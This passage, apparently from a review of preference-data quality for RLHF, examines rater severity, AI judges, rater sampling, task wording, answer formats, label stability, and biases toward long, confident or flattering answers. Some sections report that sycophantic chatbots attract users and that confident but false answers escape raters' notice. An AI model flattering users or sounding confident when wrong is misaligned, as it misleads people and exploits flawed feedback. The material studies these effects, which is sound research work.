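Their data give some reason to doubt that explanation. Most raters scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they read, which should already have evened out differences in the raters' overall severity. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each source, because they couldn't estimate a version that included the source as an extra term. With separate fits, low scores for a source may look like strict scoring when the summaries are actually worse, so the correction may have removed real differences in quality. The researchers had no independent measure of quality to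 show which ranking was right, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

The estimates are more convincing as a way to find raters who need attention. One of the fifteen raters was unusually strict and also kept to the middle of the scale. A simple agreement score would have shown that this rater differed from the others but not how, and the two habits need different feedback.

### Severity in AI raters

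AI raters can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On four sets of English essays, the AI raters' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A range across 11 models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but after allowing for this, the AI raters' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the human raters'.

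The usual test of an AI rater is how well its scores correlate with human scores. This doesn't detect how strict or lenient the rater is, because the correlation stays the same if the rater takes 100 points off every essay. All 12 models had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56. Averaging several runs of the same model doesn't remove the difference, because the model is about equally strict or lenient in every run.

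Sunkavalli also tested a remedy that works like reference items. It measures the average difference between each model's scores and human scores on 100 essays, then adjusts the model's scores on other essays by that amount. This cut the typical error on those other essays from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays cut it to 167. Most of the error remained because the gap between model and human scores also varied from essay to essay.

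A fixed correction is also limited because a rater's strictness can depend on what it is scoring. On two of the four sets of English essays, the AI raters were stricter with good essays than with weak ones. They showed no such pattern on the third set and the opposite pattern on the fourth. If a rater marks good work down more than weak work, its severity doesn't cancel out even when it scores both responses, and the gap between their scores is too small.

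Upgrading an AI rater can change how severely it scores. In one study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score for the same Brazilian essays by 133 points. If a developer scored an older model with the old version of the rater and a newer model with the new version, the newer model could look worse for that reason alone. Scoring both models' responses with the same version avoids this problem. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the fifth, a change of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

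Rater severity also depends on the scoring procedure. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the procedure moved the average scores of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100, so a severity estimate from one procedure can't be used to correct scores from another. However, AI raters don't always differ greatly from people. In *Judging the Judges*, a study of student writing in English, an AI model matched the overall severity of a human expert.

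### Differences that severity doesn't capture

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine AI models on the scale that Kennedy and colleagues had built from human answers. All nine labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. A single correction would fix that average difference, but the models' standards also depended on whom a comment was about. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's standard differed significantly from its usual one. All nine labeled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than usual, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people.

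Measuring agreement alone would have missed another problem, a faulty scale. The models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, with a score of 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But they didn't use the answer options as ordered steps. The threshold for a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for a weaker one.

Even after ratings are corrected for severity, the cases that are hard for AI raters tend to differ from those that are hard for human raters. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to ratings by 17 fairly small AI models. They called a judgment hard if the ratings remained far from the Rasch model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of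 difficulty correlated at only 0.15. Using only expert human raters and the larger AI models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the correlation for difficulty just as weak.

Judging whether a summary was consistent with the article was hard more often for the AI models (75% of judgments) than for people (51%), while judging coherence was hard less often for the models (35%) than for people (57%). Adjusting the AI labels for severity would not make the two kinds of rater interchangeable. A developer who mixes human and AI labels could use results like these to decide which pairs to send to people.

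### Choosing whom the raters represent

Raters who are equally strict can still want different things from a response, so developers also have to decide whose preferences to measure. They can address this at the design stage through random sampling, by defining a population, such as a chatbot's adult users in one country, and giving each member a known chance of selection. If most of the people selected take part, a large sample will resemble the population even in ways nobody thought to measure. Labeling projects, however, usually start with whoever signs up.

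Weighting can correct an unbalanced group of raters after the labels are collected. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are beginners, but 800 of the 1,000 raters are experts. If 70% of experts and 30% of beginners prefer a technical answer, that answer gets 62% of the raw labels, although users are evenly split. Counting each beginner 2.5 times and each expert 0.625 times brings the result back to 50%. The weighted result is less precise because 200 people now represent half the users, and the 1,000 raters give only as much information as 640 would in a balanced sample.

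Weighting assumes that the beginners who signed up resemble those who didn't. If beginners who volunteer to rate AI models like technical answers more than other beginners do, and 50% of these volunteers choose the technical answer, the weighted result is 60% instead of 50%. The labels would not reveal the error. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters.

### A lottery for raters

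*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compares selecting raters with weighting them. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. The researchers paired only scores in the PRISM dataset that the same person gave at the same point in a conversation, which canceled out each rater's overall tendency to score harshly or generously.

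They designed a lottery to select 145 of the 1,394 raters, with quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Among the lotteries that met the quotas, they used one that made the lowest selection chance of any rater as high as possible. They then trained some Llama models only on the labels from a single panel drawn by the lottery, and others on everyone's labels, weighted by each rater's chance of being on a panel. For comparison, they trained models on all the labels without weights, and on the labels from a subset of raters that PRISM's creators had chosen to represent the US.

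The test of these results used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write for an AI model. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Times each pair was used, on average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel from the lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
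| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

With the largest Llama model, the panel version beat the unweighted version in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat the unweighted version in 52.0%. Sana and colleagues take this as evidence that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, and that choosing such raters works better than weighting.

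However, better representation does not easily explain the gap between the panel and the weighted version. The researchers prove that weighting gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw, so a panel is, on average, no more representative than the weighted data. The researchers may have drawn a lucky panel, and training on several panels would show how much the result varies. Every version also had the same number of training steps, so the smaller datasets were repeated many more times. When the researchers shortened the training for the two smaller datasets, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

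The small gain from weighting also has two possible causes, because the weighted version gave every rater equal influence before applying demographic weights. In the unweighted version, raters who had labeled more pairs counted for more. Testing equal influence without demographic weights would have separated the two causes.

The quotas matched the US population only on the seven characteristics. Of the 145 people on the panel, 56 were in the US, 27 were in the UK, and most of the others were elsewhere. A retired British Christian could fill the same quotas as a retired American Christian, although the two might want different things from an AI model. The lottery drew only from people who had already joined PRISM, so it couldn't correct for who had chosen to take part. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the ranking may partly reflect that model's preferences.

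### When every rater works under the same conditions

Sampling and random assignment can't remove an influence that affects every rater. If a project pays so little per label, sets such a tight time limit or creates such a stressful workload that everyone rushes, it has no careful raters for comparison. Such pressure can even make raters agree more often. Suppose raters are evenly split between two responses, and then pressure makes each of them 65% likely to choose the first. Two raters will now agree 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, even though the responses haven't changed.

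Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, but they have no data on this yet. Most evidence of psychological strain in labeling work comes from people who screen violent or abusive material, and little is known about those who compare chatbot responses. Some people may do both jobs, and some prompts in preference data are about abuse or self-harm.

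They argue that averaging would not remove such an effect. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a response by $\delta$, the overall share moves by $f\delta$. With 20% of labels affected and a change of 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53%, however many labels the developers collect. The reward model would learn a score gap of 0.12. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning, with a penalty strength of 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of producing the favored response by 3.3. These numbers are illustrative.

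Shared conditions can also make the data look more precise than they are. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and teammates' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The typical random error in a share near 50% is then about 7 points, rather than the 1.6 points a developer would calculate by treating the raters as independent. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce wouldn't expose bias from the shared conditions, because those labels would contain it too.

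Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to look for signs of the effect in finished models. They would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety questions, and measure features such as how soon the model offers sympathy and how much of the response suggests practical help. If the hypothesis is right, unusually strong validation should appear mainly in answers to distressed users, whereas a model with a generally warm style would show it on every topic.

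Such a pattern would not show that stressed raters caused it, since a company may have designed its model to respond that way. The planned pilot study compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers used GPT-4o to judge newly generated comparisons. The pilot can check whether the measurements work, but it can't link them to the condition of human raters. A more direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with exposure to distressing material, but testing it would take individual work histories that only labeling companies have.

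A developer could get stronger evidence by deliberately varying raters' working conditions. Putting raters under stress for this would be wrong, but the developer could give a random half of them higher pay, longer breaks or less distressing material, and have both groups label the same pairs. If better conditions reduced a preference from 65% to 50%, about 170 labels per group, each from a different rater, would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

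## Why does the wording of the task not average out?

The wording of the question, like working conditions, usually affects every rater in a project. A developer can write several versions and assign them to raters at random, but the average will depend on which versions the developer happened to write, because there is no complete list of possible wordings and no midpoint between them. Averaging works better for the order of the responses because two responses have only two orders, and an equal split between them is a natural midpoint.

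Suppose a team compares a warm but vague answer with a dry but precise one, and the result depends on the question.

| Question | Raters who choose the warm answer |
|---|---|
| Which response is better? | 50% |
| Which response is more helpful? | 60% |
| Which response would you rather receive? | 65% |
| Which response is more accurate? | 30% |

If the team spreads raters evenly over these four questions, 51% choose the warm answer. If the team adds a fifth question, "Which response contains fewer errors?", and 25% of the raters who see it choose the warm answer, the average falls to 46% and the precise answer wins. The randomization worked both times, and neither the raters nor the responses changed.

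Pairing opposite wordings doesn't solve the problem either. People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Researchers running a preference study could ask half the raters which response is better and the other half which is worse. That would balance the effect of looking for strengths or faults, but it wouldn't settle whether "better" means warmer or more accurate.

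Good study design can show how much the labels depend on the wording, but it can't supply a neutral question. It can remove plain misunderstandings, such as a rater's belief that 1 is the top score, because the developers know which meaning they intended.

### Five versions of one labeling task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on instrument effects. The researchers asked 917 paid online workers whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels in each layout.

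| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

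The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The five layouts average 56.5% for offensive language, but only one of them puts both questions on one screen. If the researchers had tested four single-screen layouts, all with similar results, and one that split the questions, the average would have been about 53%.

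The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout and tested every model on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate for offensive language. These differences are modest, and some may come from the raters, because each layout had its own group of workers. No two groups used the same layout, so we can't tell how much the models would have differed if only the raters had changed.

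### Twelve designs for AI raters

AI raters make that comparison easy because researchers can run the same design again. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models label the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the models answered the two questions together (in either order) or separately, whether they saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether they had to state their confidence. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same.

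The median agreement between a model's labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same design and 0.76 when the design changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

A standard margin of error leaves out nearly all of this variation. For the share of offensive tweets, the margin from sampling 3,000 tweets is 1.5 percentage points either way. Allowing for differences between runs raises it to 1.6 points, and allowing for the choice of design raises it to 11.1. Labeling more tweets would reduce only the sampling error. The 11.1 figure also depends on the 12 designs the researchers chose, and a different set could give a larger or smaller figure.

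Developers also can't assume that a design will affect AI raters as it affects people. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the share that AI models labeled offensive by 2.7. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for a confidence score raised the average share labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

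Both studies used yes-or-no labels for single texts, so their figures don't transfer directly to preference labels. A layout that makes raters less likely to say yes has the same effect as rater severity, and may cancel out when a rater compares two responses. An instrument effect doesn't cancel out if it changes which qualities raters consider. For example, asking which response is "more accurate" favors a precise response over a warm one.

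### Changing the standard people apply

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), researchers changed how people made comparisons while holding their goals fixed. Participants learned the scoring rules of a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins and reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

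People could judge these paths by the score so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose one path collects a few coins while heading away from the destination, and the other heads straight for it but stops short. The first has the higher score, but the second reflects better decisions. An algorithm that infers the scoring rules from people's choices has to assume one of these standards, and it may learn the wrong rules if people use the other.

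The researchers tried to move people toward each standard by showing them the relevant numbers, training them, or rewording the question.

| Change | People per group | Moved choices toward score so far? | Moved choices toward quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's value on the standard | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in a new game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
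| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

The displayed numbers changed people's choices even though nobody told them to use the numbers. The wording experiment compared the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", with two alternatives, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

A new wording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. People's choices shifted only slightly in that direction, but significantly toward reflecting the quality of the decisions.

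The wording groups were tiny, and the significance tests compared individual labels, not people, so a few unusual participants could explain more of the result than the tests suggest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the two standards largely coincide when raters judge single chatbot responses, as in most preference data. But a similar conflict can arise with chatbot responses. If one answer reaches the right conclusion through a flawed argument and the other makes a small slip in a good argument, raters may choose the first when asked "Which response is correct?" and the second when asked "Which response reasons better?"

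Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this influence as a tool. A developer can decide which standard the labels should follow, then write a question that encourages annotators to apply it.

### Scores, forced choices and ties

The answer format matters as well. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses. They scored each response from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the two responses or marked no preference. A student's scores and direct choice matched 60% of the time. In 12% of cases they favored opposite responses, and in the other 28% one format gave a tie and the other a preference.

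The format may not explain all of this mismatch, because the students might also have changed their answers if they had used the same format twice. The study didn't test this. When two different students chose directly between the same responses, they agreed 59% of the time, almost as often as a single student's answers matched across formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students agreed with each other about as much when comparing as when scoring, although researchers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. The pairs that students disagreed on most sharply were mostly different in the two formats, so a pair that looks ambiguous may be hard to judge only in a particular format.

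Comparisons still have the advantage of canceling out a rater's severity, and they force raters to separate responses that might otherwise get the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI raters score most responses generously when they see them one at a time, so better and worse responses often tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found inconsistencies between AI raters' scores and their direct comparisons.

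Forcing a choice also has a drawback when raters have no preference. Suppose 40% of raters prefer response A, 20% prefer B, and 40% see no difference.

| How the project handles raters with no preference | A's share | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lets them mark a tie, then drops the ties | 67% | 0.69 |
| Lets them mark a tie, then gives each response half | 60% | 0.41 |
| Forces a choice, and they pick at random | 60% | 0.41 |
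| Forces a choice, and three quarters pick B for its neat layout | 50% | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying because a trivial habit cancels out the preference that some raters had. Dropping the ties isn't neutral either, because it limits the measurement to raters who have a preference.

Yagubyan found that forced choices between responses can overstate the evidence that one is better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that AI raters give inconsistent verdicts mostly on close pairs, so combining their verdicts from both orders produces a reasonable tie. But every model tested was also inconsistent on some pairs that people had ranked far apart. A tie may therefore mean that the model failed to detect a difference that is clear to people.

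Options such as "slightly better" let raters express a weak preference, but those labels may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices had low consistency, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out close decisions.

Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge. A single "no preference" option doesn't distinguish a programmer who has checked two solutions and found them equally good from someone who can't read the code. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often raters use it, and not penalizing them for it. Frequent use may mean that the criterion is unclear or that the prompt needs an expert. Raters who satisfice can also use the option to avoid effort, so a project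 should check whether a few people account for most of its use.

### Is there a stable preference to measure?

Raters may have no opinion on a question even when it is clearly worded. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when surveys repeated the same political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels have the same problem. They divide labels into four types and applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

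| Type | What happened | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference but answered anyway | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules scored 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
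| Genuine preference | The rater had a real but unsettled view | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would treat these types differently, excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where raters construct preferences, fixing the task where it causes artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also classified the cases partly by content, treating inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score over another. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category.

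The study's broader inconsistency rates also need careful interpretation. The same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm scores. Most of these pairs were not identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same response to the same prompt, and the other 71 could include reasonable reactions to different responses.

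PluriHarms had no exact repeats. Its 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged that people should find one prompt more harmful than the other. They counted 240 cases as inconsistent, but in 106 of these the rater had given the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the two prompts equivalent.

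| Subject of the prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

For the app, many raters changed their scores, but the changes went in both directions and nearly canceled out. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, and adding more raters wouldn't correct that shift. However, only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts. The Goldman Sachs scores were close to zero, so they had little room to change between wordings.

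Even a truly inconsistent rater may have a preference. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes choose the response they like less. Suppose a rater would choose A over B 75% of the time, a preference with log-odds of 1.1. If the two choices are independent, the rater will choose the same response twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). That is not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, even though the preference is real and worth learning from.

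*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a similar pattern in PRISM. People differed in stable ways in what they rewarded, but estimates of any one person's preferences from a short history were hard to reproduce. Judgments can be quite consistent when the task is suitable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were rather than which was better, and they gave highly consistent answers when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order.

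### What filtering by consistency removes

The finding that filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm in PluriHarms depends on how the study measured consistency. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided this by the variation expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. A rater who considers some privacy prompts harmless and others dangerous can therefore look inconsistent without contradicting themselves.

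The measure can also favor strict raters, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Suppose a lenient rater gives five prompts on one theme scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A rater who is 30 points stricter would give them 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, because the scale stops at 100. The variance falls from 200 to 64, although both raters apply their standards perfectly. Dividing by the rater's usual variation only partly corrects for this if the rater reaches the top of the scale more often on some themes than on others. This may partly explain why the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores.

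The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts change just because the group is different.

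Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied more between harm themes than between raters, which suggests looking for difficult topics as well as careless raters.

### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. After four of each worker's choices, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they chose it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the worker didn't report the change. Many justified the response they had rejected.

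This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to judge from memory whether it was the one they had chosen. Someone could choose an answer for a good reason, such as a correct date, and then forget most of its wording. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant explicitly said the response was the wrong one, so those who suspected a technical fault but carried on counted as not noticing. Some people wrote reasons that matched their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task.

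A direct test of stability would show participants both responses again and ask them to choose, which Wu didn't do. The 91% is also not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary labeling software records the choice before asking for a reason.

The experiment gives developers reason to distrust written justifications, since people can explain a choice they never made. It also suggests that raters won't reliably notice when software records the wrong answer. Wu points to a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

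Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. But the small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. This attenuation hardly affects accuracy, because a reward model can rank responses correctly while understating the gaps between them. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss much of the instability.

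### Interviews, pilots and repeated items

Cognitive interviews are a good way to find misunderstandings before collecting labels. A researcher asks raters to explain what they think a question means and how they reach their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people. If people read "helpful" differently, the developers can decide which meaning they intend and rewrite the question.

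A pilot can then measure how much the labels differ between the remaining wordings. If 50% of raters choose the warmer response under one wording and 60% do under another, about 390 independent labels per wording give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot can't show which wording is right. Developers can compare accuracy labels with careful fact-checks, but for an overall preference they have to choose the wording that best expresses what they want to measure and report how much the alternatives change the results.

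Developers can also ask about accuracy, clarity and tone separately. This shows how each quality contributes to the overall judgment, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The tweet experiments also suggest that putting several questions on one screen can change the answers.

Repeated items measure how stable the labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would cost $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is enough to identify only very erratic raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the typical random error in that figure is still about 9 percentage points.

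Repeating items in the same wording can't show whether the wording shapes the answers. A project could use the original wording for half of the repeats and an equivalent one for the rest. If raters repeat their first answer 80% of the time with the original wording and 68% with the new one, the change in wording accounts for the extra 12 points of disagreement.

Repeats also won't detect groups that consistently read a criterion differently. Researchers can check for this by testing for differential item functioning, where people from different groups answer one question differently even when their answers to related questions match. Suppose programmers and teachers give a set of step-by-step answers the same scores for accuracy and clarity, but 70% of the teachers call them helpful and only 45% of the programmers do. Interviews can help determine whether the groups understand "helpful" differently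 or want different things from an answer. If they understand the word differently, the developers should rewrite the question. If they want different things, a wording that made them agree would hide a real difference in preferences.

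## Why do preferences for length, confidence and flattery survive randomization?

Randomization can't remove a preference for longer, more confident or more flattering answers, because these features belong to the answers themselves. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and raters' preference for length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one. Coming first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing either answer. The longer answer then wins 75.0% of the time when it comes first and 52.5% when it comes second. Balancing the order cancels the advantage of coming first, but the longer answer still wins 63.8% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.57, only slightly below the original 0.6.

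Hiding the model's name or giving the pair to a different rater doesn't change the length of either answer. Adding raters with the same taste for length only makes the 63.8% estimate more precise. The taste would cancel out if as many raters disliked length as liked it, but random assignment doesn't create that balance.

Unlike position, length can also affect the reward model's scores, because the model's input is the prompt and the text of one response. The input doesn't include where the response appeared on the screen, and when the order is random, position is unrelated to anything in the text. A reward model that adds about 0.57 to the score of the longer answer fits the labels better than one that doesn't, and it will give similar bonuses to new answers that no rater has judged.

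People's preference for a flattering chatbot can have little to do with the order in which they try the options. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% under an even split. Trying a system first made no detectable difference to whether people chose it. People who chose the sycophantic system were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

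### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss errors. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts had no style instruction. Others asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model hardly knew the topic, or for an authoritative, persuasive one. Still others varied complexity, asking for short words suitable for a child or for an expert's technical language. Raters never saw these instructions.

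Separate groups of paid online workers rated the 1,500 answers for overall quality, checked them for seven kinds of error, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style requested | Marked factually wrong by raters | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
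| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. The researchers checked only 50 to 60 answers per style, so the assertive answers may not really have been less accurate. The evidence that raters missed more errors in assertive answers is stronger, because the gap between researchers and raters was 17 points wider for those answers than for cautious ones, a little over twice its typical random error. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. Complex language had no such effect on raters, who marked about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

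As usual with content features, the instructions that changed the tone also changed some of what the answers said. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Raters gave the cautious answers the lowest quality scores and the assertive ones slightly higher scores than the answers with no instruction. Across all the answers, quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, because people may perceive a good answer as a confident one. In an earlier part of the study, they compared overall scores with the errors that a different group had marked. Refusing a request lowered an answer's score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A confident falsehood can therefore still score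 well, either because raters don't notice it or because they lower the score only a little when they do.

RLHF may add to the problem. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores but without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

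*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later supported the concern about tone and extended it beyond English, although relying on an answer isn't the same as preferring it. The persuasive styles in the detective debates, which moved verdicts by 8.6 points, are also content features.

### Length and the impression of accuracy

People may reward a feature that they never mention when asked what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* examined this in PRISM, where participants rated the importance of several qualities before they talked to any model. They rated being factual and informative at 88.7 out of 100 on average, second only to being helpful and relevant. The survey didn't ask about length. Participants then scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale.

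Among 29,347 answers, length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for its other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The corresponding increases were 3.69 points for similarity to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14. Later in the conversations, when both answers came from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

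After each conversation, participants also rated how factual their top-scoring answer was. Of the 12 features analyzed, length correlated most strongly with these ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 0.09 standard deviations more factual. The same increase in the density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a rough sign of factual content, was associated with a rating only 0.01 standard deviations higher.

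These correlations could have arisen without length misleading anyone. Longer answers may have contained more correct information, in which case participants were right to call them more factual and informative. Or participants may have liked an answer for another reason and then rated everything about it highly. Nobody independently checked which answers were accurate, so we can't tell whether either explanation is right or length created a false impression.

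Some people also want longer answers. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for more length or detail, and 7% asked for less. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. If the labels are meant to capture what users want, part of the 5.56 points belongs in them.

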